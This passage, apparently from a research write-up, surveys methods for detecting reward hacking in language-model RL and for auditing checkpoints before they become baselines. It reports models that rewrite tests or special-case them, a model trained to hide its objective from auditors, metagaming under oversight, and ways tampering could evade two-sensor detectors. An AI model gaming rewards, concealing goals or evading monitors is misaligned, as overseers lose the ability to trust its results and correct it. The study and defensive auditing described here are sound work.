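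1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, by default 5,000. Only one copy trains on the new experience.
2. It runs both copies in the task and estimates their returns with the current agent's learned reward model and value function, which it keeps fixed during scoring.
3. It accepts the experience if the copy that used it scores at least as well as the other copy. Otherwise it discards the experience.

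One method tests whether a forecast policy would be worse by the agent's current standards. It is not an anomaly detector, since a strange but better policy would pass. It is still relevant to the choice of lag, because a difference can appear only if there is enough training between the standard and the policy under test.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy just before and just after one gradient step, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. They attribute this to the policy changing its behaviour only once the value function assigns the new behaviour a higher value. By then, the value function and the reward model both already score the hack favourably, so neither can serve as an independent standard. When the copies instead train for many updates, a single experience has time to change the policy, while the evaluator stays as it was before the change.

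Training the copies for longer generally makes a difference between them easier to detect. If the return from one test run has variance σ² and the method uses k runs per copy, the difference between the copies' mean returns has variance at most 2σ²/k. This limit doesn't depend on how long the copies trained, whereas the expected difference generally grows with training. With the method's default of 20 runs, the standard error is at most about 0.32σ, so a difference close to zero after one update can't be distinguished from noise. A longer gap between checkpoints helps a lagged reference in the same way, as long as the measurement noise stays about the same.

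The evidence for the one-step failure comes from Box Moving, a small grid task in which a bonus gives the agent an incentive to push a box in the wrong direction. In the same task, forecasts that were too short slowed the agent's learning of the hack but did not fully prevent it. Across seven grid and simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. But in five of those tasks, freezing the reward model after pretraining did as well without forecasts. The method needs initial data without hacks, and it fails if the evaluator already values the hack.

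A lagged reference shares a problem with an early version of the method, which compared one forecast copy with the current policy. The copy sometimes looked better only because it had trained for longer and picked up useful skills. Opryshko and colleagues solved this with the second copy, which trains for equally long without the new experience. A monitoring team could do something similar by returning to the old checkpoint and training a second model without the suspicious rollouts. Any remaining difference would come from those rollouts and random variation, but the team would have to choose which rollouts to leave out and do the extra training. On the simulated robots, the method made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, even though it checked only experiences with unexpected rewards.

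### When hacking begins

To set a lag, a team needs to know how fast hacking spreads. Published onset times are hard to compare because researchers define onset differently. Deng and colleagues date onset to the point when half of the rollouts hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking when its hacks outnumber its correct responses, or when its accuracy falls below half the base model's. If 30 of 100 rollouts are hacks, 20 are correct and 50 fail, the model is hacking by the second definition but not by the first. With 50 hacks and 50 correct responses, it is hacking only by the first definition.

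In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL where they could locate the onset more carefully. A language model judge scores responses against a written rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 to the reward when a response contains a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues used the score without this bonus to measure quality. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical questions from HealthBench, with one run for each feature on each dataset. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

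Two measurements, both averaged over five steps, define the onset. One is the average reward that comes from the bonus, with a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. The other is the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature, with a threshold of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. Each of the 12 pairs of thresholds gives a candidate onset, which is the first step at which both measurements reach their thresholds. The most common candidate becomes the official onset, and the earliest and latest give a range. The range was only four steps wide in one run but 142 steps wide in another, so for a gradual hack the onset depends heavily on the thresholds.

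The official onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking tended to start later when, during the first 60 steps, the rewarded feature was less common in good responses than in poor ones. This makes sense, because in that case training for quality initially works against the feature. But there were only six runs, and a team would have to know the feature in advance to measure this.

Self-praise on HealthBench began late, at step 460, but grew quickly, with all of its candidate onsets falling within six steps. When the hacking began, a comparison with a frozen reference would have included 460 steps of other changes, whereas a comparison with a 50-step lag would have included only 50.

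The speed of growth varied widely too. On HealthBench, the run that rewarded particular words went from 20% to 60% of responses containing the feature in 18 steps (about 2.2 percentage points per step). The VerInstruct run that rewarded a fixed format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% (about 0.07 points per step). If an alarm requires a rise of 20 points, the detector needs a lag of about nine steps at the faster speed and 280 at the slower one. These speeds are approximate because Wang and colleagues smoothed only the format figures.

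Pan and colleagues' sudden shifts in behaviour appeared between networks of different sizes, so they do not provide a speed of change during training.

### Finding the onset afterwards

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could find the onset in the training log without the separate quality score. Their main detector is a language model agent that reads prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from different steps. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and then narrows down when the shortcut became common. They compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the same Qwen3.5-plus model. A simpler monitor, also based on that model, judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, taking each step in isolation.

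| Run | Onset (range) | Specialised agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alarm |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alarm |
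| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The specialised agent's estimates all fell within the range or at most six steps outside it. The simple monitor missed three runs completely, and giving it the scores as well did not help. A polite closing line looks harmless in a single response, so a monitor may need to compare responses from different stages of training to recognise it as a shortcut. This supports using an older reference, although these detectors read text rather than measuring activations.

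The table does not show how much warning a team would get during training. The detectors worked on complete logs, so they could use responses from after the onset to find it. Wang and colleagues also scored them only on the six runs in which hacking occurred, so the false alarm rate is unknown. In an exploratory test with another model, an agent that looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints recognised the hack but placed the onset at step 631 instead of 116. Similarly, a large gap from a frozen reference late in the run doesn't reveal, when used alone, when the change began.

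### Warnings before the decline

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, claim to provide a warning during training. Their test changes a response's format while keeping its content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and records how much the judge's score falls. It then changes the content while keeping the format. If the average falls are F for format and C for content, the test computes

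G = F / (F + C + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mostly on format, which suggests that the model is exploiting the judge. Another part of the system tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and raises an alarm when it drops unusually far.

Akter and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of task, model size, training method and judge, with ten checkpoints in each run and 1,200 response pairs labelled by people. The alarm came a median of three checkpoints (interquartile range two to four) before the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's responses fell below half. With GPT-4 as the judge on a summarization task, the judge's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the run, and the alarm came at checkpoint 4.

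This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's procedure, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them. The reported alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4 fall within that period. The procedure also specifies a 50-checkpoint window for tracking the correlation, although each run had only ten checkpoints. If Akter and colleagues spread their 1,200 labels evenly, each checkpoint had fewer than four, too few to estimate a correlation. The paper also measures warning time back from a visible decline in quality, so hacking may have started some time before the alarm.

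In the paper's experiments with games, simulated robots and other small environments, experts labelled 2,156 episodes, of which 21.3% contained hacking. The paper classes 67% of the hacking patterns as gradual, 24% as sudden and 9% as intermittent. These proportions are only a rough guide and may not apply to language models, but they suggest that using only a short lag would miss many hacks.

A detector that reads activations might find earlier signs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns about a faulty reward before it starts hacking often. They trained seven models on 3,200 programming problems with incomplete tests. A program could pass by redefining equality, exiting early or changing the test configuration. They gave the model a fixed set of problems and solutions at each checkpoint and asked whether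 each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5.

The ability to judge correctness rose first, then the ability to predict test results, and then reasoning about exploits. All three rose before hacking became sustained. The ratings also predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. In the run the paper describes in most detail, the share of programs passing the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while hacking rose to nearly 65% over the last 60 steps.

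If the model's internal changes start before the hacks, a reference just old enough to predate the hacks may already contain some of those changes. The team might then need a longer lag for activations than for text. But learning to program also involves getting better at judging correctness and test results, and Beigi and colleagues note that a model can use the same ability to satisfy both the tests and the task. An alarm based on this ability could therefore flag useful learning. In one of their examples, the model was already using an equality trick at step 40, believing it was a correct solution, and recognised it as a cheat only by step 140. The warning from internal changes therefore comes before frequent hacking, but not necessarily before the first hack.

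Beigi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the model's activations that matched each ability. They computed each direction at one checkpoint, by comparing cases rated high and low, and applied it unchanged to all the others. A team could not compute a direction for exploit reasoning at a checkpoint where the model never shows any, so it would have to take one from a later checkpoint or an earlier run. The study covers only programming, and its questions and ratings target kinds of exploit the experimenters already knew about.

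### Keeping references of several ages

A team can estimate how fast hacking develops by running smaller trials with loopholes it knows about. Opryshko and colleagues suggest choosing the length of their forecasts in a similar way, by adding an experience that changes the best policy and counting how many updates the agent needs to learn the new one. To choose a lag, the team would record the detector's average score at every step of a trial and measure how fast it rises once hacking starts. It should also run trials without the loophole and measure how fast the score rises from useful learning.

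The trials should follow the main run's recipe closely. Deng and colleagues found that ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse, while a better order of the same problems delayed its onset by 96.6%. A team also needs several trials so that it can plan for an unusually early onset as well as a typical one. Deng and colleagues' simulator predicted the early end of the range (the 20th percentile) only slightly better than five real runs did, with an average loss of 7.9% against 8.3%.

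The speed of growth may carry over from trials better than the onset does. In CHERRL's fixed-format run, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 316 to step 262, but growth from 20% to 30% still took about 140 steps. This result comes from one task and one model, and growth was less stable on the other task in the same test.

Because speeds vary so much, the team should keep references of several ages. The table assumes an alarm threshold of 3. The last column also assumes the team knows only that useful learning raises the score by between 0.01 and 0.03 per step, so the team adds 0.03L to the threshold to avoid alarms from the fastest learning. If learning is at its slowest, hacking has to raise the score by more than 0.02 + 3/L per step to trigger an alarm.

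| Age of reference, in steps | Slowest hack detected, no learning | Gap from learning at 0.02 per step | Slowest hack sure to be detected, learning speed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 250 | 0.012 | 5 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 (frozen, at the end of the run) | 0.003 | 20 | 0.023 |

When there is no useful learning, switching from a 250-step lag to the frozen reference makes the detector four times as sensitive. The switch helps much less when the speed of learning is uncertain, and no reference of any age can then guarantee detection of a hack that raises the score by less than 0.02 per step. The team can lower that limit by measuring useful learning more precisely or by choosing a score that learning affects less.

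References of different ages also help show when a change happened. If the score jumps by 5 and stays there, the alarm lasts for 10 steps with the youngest reference, 50 with the next, 250 with the third, and indefinitely with the frozen one. An alarm from only the older references suggests a slow change rather than a jump. Extra references create more work, because if each flags 1% of ordinary rollouts, four could flag up to 4% between them.

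Before the run starts, the team should write down which changes its references would miss. With the ages in the table and no useful learning, these include any steady rise in the score slower than 0.003 per step over 1,000 steps, and any hack that never raises the score by 3. If hacking comes and goes on a 50-step cycle, the references from 50 and 250 steps ago are at the same point in the cycle as the current policy, so only the other references can reveal it. A hack already present at the same rate in the starting checkpoint produces no gap at any age.

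## Vetting a checkpoint before it becomes the baseline

A lagged reference moves forward on a schedule, whatever the policy has learned, but in a chained audit the reference moves only after people have examined a newer checkpoint and accepted it. Suppose a team has accepted the coding model's checkpoint from step 200 and now wants to replace it with the one from step 400. The detector fitted at step 200 has raised many alarms, some because the model learned to debug and some because it special-cased the tests. The team has to tell these alarms apart before making either behaviour part of the baseline.

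### The steps of one audit

The audit could go as follows:

1. The team saves the step-400 checkpoint, then either stops training or lets it continue on a branch that it may have to discard.
2. It lists what has changed since step 200.
3. It sorts each change into skill, hacking or unresolved.
4. It accepts the new checkpoint, rolls back to the old one, or retrains, for example from step 200 with the loophole closed.
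5. If it accepts, it fits a new detector and sets a new threshold, using only cases that passed the audit.

Branching is usually faster than stopping. If the audit takes as long as 50 training steps, stopping delays the run by 50 steps whatever the result. Branching causes no delay if the checkpoint passes. If the checkpoint fails, the team discards 50 steps of training but is no further behind than if it had stopped. The drawback is that an unvetted policy keeps running, which matters if it might do harm outside its test environment. OpenAI stopped instead after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments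 and extend its monitoring.

To list the changes, the team gives both checkpoints the same problems and tools, so that any difference comes from training. It then groups the rollouts by how the model earned the reward and compares how common each group is at the two checkpoints. The list should also include behaviours that have become rarer. If the model used to run its code before submitting it and no longer does, it may have found a way to pass that doesn't depend on the code working.

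### Closing the suspected loophole

The most direct test of a suspected hack is to remove the opportunity for it and see whether performance survives. If the model may have learned to rewrite the tests, the team takes away its permission to edit them and runs both checkpoints again. The surviving share of the improvement is

(new pass rate − old pass rate, loophole closed) / (new pass rate − old pass rate, loophole open).

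Suppose the old checkpoint passes 20% of the problems whether the loophole is open or closed, while the new one passes 70% with it open and 35% with it closed. Closing the loophole reduces the improvement from 50 points to 15, so 30% of the apparent improvement remains.

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by GRPO on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the function that tests their code. On new LeetCode problems, the trained Phi model hacked 99.9% of the time when it could rewrite that function and solved only 1.2% of the problems when it could not. For Llama, the figures were 78.9% and 1.9%. Yet the trained Phi model solved 57.3% of HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. A team that checked only general coding ability might have missed the problem, so teams should test a checkpoint with the loophole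 closed, on the kind of task where the model could have learned the hack.

A model may score low with the loophole closed even if it has the skill, because it may keep attempting the old exploit on problems it could solve. The team can check by training a copy for a few more steps with the loophole closed. If the score recovers quickly, the model probably had the skill already.

An audit can also mislead because of when it is run. Across five random seeds for each model, Wu and Tang found that hacking came in three phases. In about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed, because their own solutions could not pass the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always succeeded, and hacking became dominant.

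An audit at step 20 would have found that hacking had fallen and honest attempts had risen since the start, so the team might well have accepted the checkpoint. To avoid this mistake, the team should count failed hacking attempts as well as successful ones, and look back over the whole run. It should also check how often honest work earns a reward. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner. When they used easier problems, Phi never returned to hacking, though Llama did. A checkpoint that rarely succeeds honestly is therefore a riskier baseline than its current hacking rate suggests.

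### Hidden checks and human readers

A team can close a loophole only if it first suspects one. Hidden checks, such as extra tests that don't affect the reward, can reveal hacks that nobody has thought of and help the team estimate how common hacking is. If 1% of passing rollouts were hacks, the chance of finding none in 299 randomly chosen passing rollouts would be just under 5%. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore reasonable evidence that the share is below 1%, provided the checks catch every hack. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts.

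People should also read some rollouts, both flagged and unflagged. Suppose the old detector flags 1,600 of 12,800 recent rollouts. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged rollouts and find 20 hacks, which suggests about 160 hacks among all the flagged rollouts. They also read 300 of the 11,200 unflagged rollouts and find no hacks. By the same reasoning as before, there could still be about 110 hacks among the unflagged rollouts. If the reviewers had read only flagged rollouts, they could not have estimated how many hacks the detector missed.

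A fixed set of checks can miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and improved its training and monitoring before restoring limited access. A monitoring team should turn each missed hack into a new check and run it on the accepted checkpoints as well as the candidate. If an accepted checkpoint fails, the current baseline may already contain the hack.

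The policy may also behave differently if it detects a check. Researchers at OpenAI use the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's scenario. They observed more of it across alignment tests, capability tests and games, and warn that it may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning. Hidden checks should therefore look like ordinary training tasks, and the absence of such reasoning is only weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a check.

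Training can affect a model's written reasoning. If graders that help set the reward can read it, the model has an incentive to make it look good. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI training runs in which graders had this access. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Before using a model's reasoning to decide whether it meant to cheat, an auditor should still find out whether the graders saw that reasoning.

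### Probes for hacks that people know about

If the team has examples of hacking from earlier runs, it can train a probe to recognise similar activity inside the new checkpoint. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) tests whether such a probe works on models that mix good and bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned three models with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder features to tell the two apart. The classifier scores every token, and the monitor averages the scores over tokens and layers.

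They then applied the monitor to unseen adapters trained on data containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. The average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples, though it partly levelled off for Qwen. The table shows how well the monitor's verdicts match GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, measured by F1 score. This score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks that the monitor catches, and its maximum is 1.

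| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The F1 scores in the lower rows could be less impressive than they look, because a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.95 if 90% of a model's answers were hacks. The classifier also learned to separate two adapters rather than honest answers from hacked ones, so it may partly respond to differences in style between their training data. Wilhelm and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to hacks that a model discovers by reinforcement learning. The rising average is still useful for an audit, which can compare the old and new checkpoints' scores on the same prompts. The comparison should cover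 all of the model's reasoning, because the signal was strongest early in Llama and late in Qwen.

Wu and Tang's method needs no examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday subjects for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of evaluation. The sentences in a pair differed only in the concept. For each concept, they averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a direction, and used the other 20 to confirm that it worked. They then measured how strongly the coding rollouts' activations pointed in each direction.

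The shortcut direction tracked hacking most closely. Its average score rose with the hacking rate when the models could rewrite the tests and stayed level when they could not. The deception and evaluation-awareness directions gave weaker and less consistent results. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. This suggests that an audit that tests only for signs of deception could miss ordinary hacks.

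The directions also hardly changed during training. When Wu and Tang recomputed them on the trained models, the cosine similarity with the originals was at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. A team could therefore compute the shortcut direction at step 200 and apply it at step 400. It should repeat the similarity check at every audit, since the frozen probe in the Olmo coding run described earlier lost accuracy. Not every shortcut is a hack, because a faster correct algorithm is also a shortcut.

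A probe may also add nothing to a simple check of the output. One experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems with a faulty answer checker and printed the wrong but rewarded answer in the prompt. Within about five steps, the model copied that answer every time. A probe separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack. Before the model began its answer, the probe was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.565. The experimenter then required several lines of working, hoping to produce a hack that looked like honest reasoning, but the model solved the problems honestly instead.

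These experiments used one tiny model on an artificial task, and each was run only once. Still, they suggest running the easy output checks first, then using probes on the changes those checks cannot settle. The comparison with the prompt worked so well only because the experimenter knew exactly what the hack was.

### Two sensors with one honest cause

Some changes will pass every available test in a way that no trusted case did. ARC's two-sensor proposal is meant for such cases, and here the visible and hidden tests would be the sensors. Comparing only the two results would miss a program that overwrites the code that runs both sets of tests. ARC's full proposal could in principle catch it, because it examines why the results agree.

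In this example with invented numbers, each set of tests gets a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Half of the programs in the trusted set are correct, so correctness contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the covariance between the two scores, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Another 0.1% of the trusted rollouts tamper with both sets of tests, which contributes about 0.001. If the two contributions are additive, tampering accounts for about 0.4% of the total.

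With a tolerance of 1%, an explanation may leave out tampering as a reason the visible and hidden tests agree. It must still cover each result in the new case, so it can include the facts that tampering makes the visible tests pass and that it makes the hidden tests pass. For a new program that tampers, this explanation covers both results but not their agreement, so the detector flags the program. A debugged program passes both sets because it is correct. Correctness accounts for 99.6% of the agreement, so no acceptable explanation can leave it out, and the detector accepts the program even if no trusted program involved debugging.

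If tampering made up 1% of the trusted rollouts, it would account for nearly 4% of the agreement. An explanation would then have to include the tampering, and the detector would accept it. The two-sensor proposal still depends on a fairly clean trusted set. It also needs a method for computing these explanations, and none exists for large models.

The former ARC researcher who came up with the nanobot example discusses the related idea that half-finished tampering leaves the sensors inconsistent. If an AI tampers with two cameras and someone deletes one of those actions, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. Deleting part of an honest defence may let the robber succeed, but both cameras will still show the same thing. A detector could therefore delete parts of a plan and look for predictions that contradict each other.

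The researcher likes the idea but has several objections. Nobody knows how to delete part of the reason a plan works, rather than one of its actions. Trying every subset of actions takes too long, since 20 actions have more than a million subsets, though a clever search might solve this. The other objections are harder to answer. An AI could hire people to do all the tampering, so that deleting that one action leaves no half-finished result. An honest AI could also set off the alarm. If a robber attacks both cameras and the AI defends both, deleting half of the defence leaves the cameras inconsistent. ARC accepts that this last case is a weak point and has no solution for it.

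A coding team can try a crude version, because a coding agent's edits and commands are already separate actions. For a rollout with ten edits, removing each edit and each pair takes 55 reruns. The objections still apply, since a single script could disable both sets of tests, and an honest model that repairs two broken test files would look inconsistent if the team removed one repair. The results would help a reviewer decide what to read but could not settle the question alone.

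### What auditors found in a model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of model audits is an auditing game at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the supposed errors of reward models, which score responses in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it to hide what it was doing. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

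Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace a strange behaviour to the model's knowledge of reward model errors and identify more than 90% of the errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that knowledge, or how long it spent without discovering it.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature linked to reward model errors | 1.5 |
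| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviours, then related features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Writing the start of the model's reply, then searching the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Questions and answers only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents in the data, although these made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences sampled (0.01%). Marks and colleagues think the fourth team had too many possible explanations to consider. Without the training data, for example, it could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour separately. The teams also spent time on false leads, such as looking for secret messages in the population figures that the model often quoted.

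This is a good reason to give auditors in a chained audit the weights, the rollouts and the training data, not just chat access. But the game was easier than a real audit in one respect, because some of the training data described the hidden knowledge in plain words. A policy that discovers a hack by trial and error leaves no such description, although its rollouts do show the hack. The game was harder in another respect, because Marks and colleagues barred the teams from comparing the altered training data with Anthropic's real data and restricted their use of other models. In a chained audit, comparing the new checkpoint with the last accepted one is the main tool. The game also had only four teams, of different sizes, so it is weak evidence about which methods work best.

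An open replication suggests that auditing early may be easier than auditing late. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to behave in a similar way and tested it with an automated audit, in which Claude devised strategies for getting the model to reveal its objective and tried them in conversation. The strategies worked before the model learned to hide the objective. Afterwards, the model almost never revealed it, even when Claude already knew the objective. A team could therefore have found the objective by auditing an earlier checkpoint, but would have learned almost nothing by questioning only the final model. However, the experimenters taught concealment in a separate stage, and a policy that learned hacking and concealment together might never go through a phase when it is this easy to audit.

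### Comparing the internals of two checkpoints

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with the model's internal features. They used an existing sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model, not the altered one. One feature was active when the altered model exploited several different errors and when it read documents describing them. Auditors may therefore be able to reuse tools built for an older checkpoint. However, in the original model the feature was mostly active on chemistry and other technical text, so its role would not have been obvious. The researchers did not run an auditing game and do not know whether the feature would have helped an audit team.

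Model diffing is a more systematic version of this approach. The team runs the same text through both checkpoints, finds the features whose activity changed most, and reads the passages where each is most active. This produces a list of internal changes to investigate. Marks and colleagues briefly tried stage-wise model diffing, which follows how features change from one stage of training to the next. They found it ineffective on their model but did not study it enough to be confident.

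The size of an internal change is a poor guide to whether the change is good. The experimenter who worked on arithmetic also compared Qwen2.5-0.5B before and after honest training, with no loophole. The weights had changed by only about 0.03% on average, but the last layer's activations had changed by about 25%. Random weight changes of the same size moved the deep activations roughly a hundredth as much. In the early and middle layers, five directions accounted for 60% to 77% of the change. Diffing can therefore reduce the effects of training to a fairly short list of changes, but even honest training produces large ones, so the team still needs other tests to sort the good from the bad.

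### Audits that decide whether training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a long-term goal and accepts that an equally rigorous argument will be hard to make for AI.

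*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for training safety. Under these guidelines, a second person looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers look for its cause by repeating parts of the training with selected changes. A monitoring team could use the same method to decide how to retrain from step 200, leaving out one group of suspect tasks at a time.

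Another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. Tracing makes rolling back more reliable because deleting the step-400 checkpoint does not remove its influence if it has already graded rollouts for another run.

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions. OpenAI hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, much as an audit team would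 return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain.

Other reviews concerned containment. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1 with stronger safeguards. A secure test environment does not show that the policy has stopped gaming its reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public, but those stages are much further apart than two checkpoints in one run.

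Frequent audits would depend on automation. In OpenAI's monitoring system, classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. An audit could use the same sequence and leave only the unresolved cases to people. These accounts come mostly from OpenAI, and they describe rules for continuing training or releasing a model. A monitoring team must also decide what its detector should treat as normal from then on.

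### When to move the baseline

Factories have long made a similar decision in statistical process control, where engineers plot measurements against limits calculated from a period of steady production, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. They leave an extreme measurement out of that calculation only if they find and remove a specific cause for it. They recompute the limits when the process has clearly changed, they know why, they want the change, and they expect it to last, but not just because there have been many alarms.

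These conditions also apply well to a training run. Debugging meets them if its rate has risen and stayed up, the rollouts show how the debugging works, and the gains hold up on hidden tests. Special-casing fails because nobody wants it. An unexplained general drift in the activations also fails, even if the model seems to behave well. In that case, the team should keep the old reference and continue to investigate.

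Accepting a checkpoint does not mean accepting all its rollouts. The team should leave out both the hacks and the unresolved cases when it fits the new detector. If a share h of the candidate cases are hacks and the audit removes a share s of them, without removing honest cases, the contamination of the new trusted set is

h(1 − s) / (1 − hs).

If h is 3%, an audit that removes 90% of the hacks leaves 0.3% contamination, and one that removes 60% leaves 1.2%. To meet ARC's rule with a tolerance of 1%, the audit would have to remove at least 67% of the hacks.

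The team also decides how common each skill is in the trusted set. If debugging has passed the audit but makes up only 0.5% of the available cases, the team can add more examples until the detector treats it as normal. The team should keep some of the old trusted cases so the detector doesn't start flagging skills that have become rare.

As a final test, before putting the new detector into service, the team should check that it still flags the rejected hacks. If many now pass, the new trusted set may contain similar hacks that the audit missed, or an accepted skill may look too similar to the hacks for this detector to tell them apart. Either way, the team should keep the old detector running and re-examine the new trusted set. If hacking is widespread in the new checkpoint, the team should also roll back the weights, since a good detector doesn't stop the policy from hacking.

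### Whether the audit defeats the purpose

Anomaly detection is attractive because the team does not have to define good behaviour, only to collect examples of it and flag whatever is different. An audit seems to bring that problem back, since somebody has to decide whether each new behaviour is a real skill. If the team can decide that reliably, it could put the same judgement into the reward and have no hacking to detect.

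A run of 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 256,000 rollouts, too many for a team to spend an hour on each. The team can instead spend an hour on each of a few hundred, chosen from the main kinds of change, and use the detector to apply the results to the rest. An audit can also use evidence that would be hard to include in a reward function, such as how closing a loophole affects a whole checkpoint. Because the policy receives no reward for passing the audit, training puts no direct pressure on it to fool the auditors, though some indirect pressure remains if the team keeps retraining until a checkpoint passes.

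The former ARC researcher considers a similar arrangement, in which a slow but trustworthy model gives the right answers and a detector must quickly notice when a faster model departs from them. The researcher doubts that the slow model would help build the detector, because the two models may reach the same answer in completely different ways. For example, a chess program and an exhaustive search can choose the same move without any similar steps. A chained audit avoids part of this problem because it uses the slow judgement only to label examples. But the detector then has the usual weakness of relying on a trusted set, which is that it depends on how well the examples represent later cases.

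More auditing does not help when people could not recognise a hack even with plenty of time. If the model writes a program too complex for anyone to understand, and it passes every hidden test, an auditor has no better information than the reward function used. ARC developed mechanistic anomaly detection for this situation, and a chained audit does not solve it. The team can still keep such cases out of the trusted set and accept the resulting alarms, but the reference model will then fall further behind the policy.

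## How errors add up along a chain of audits

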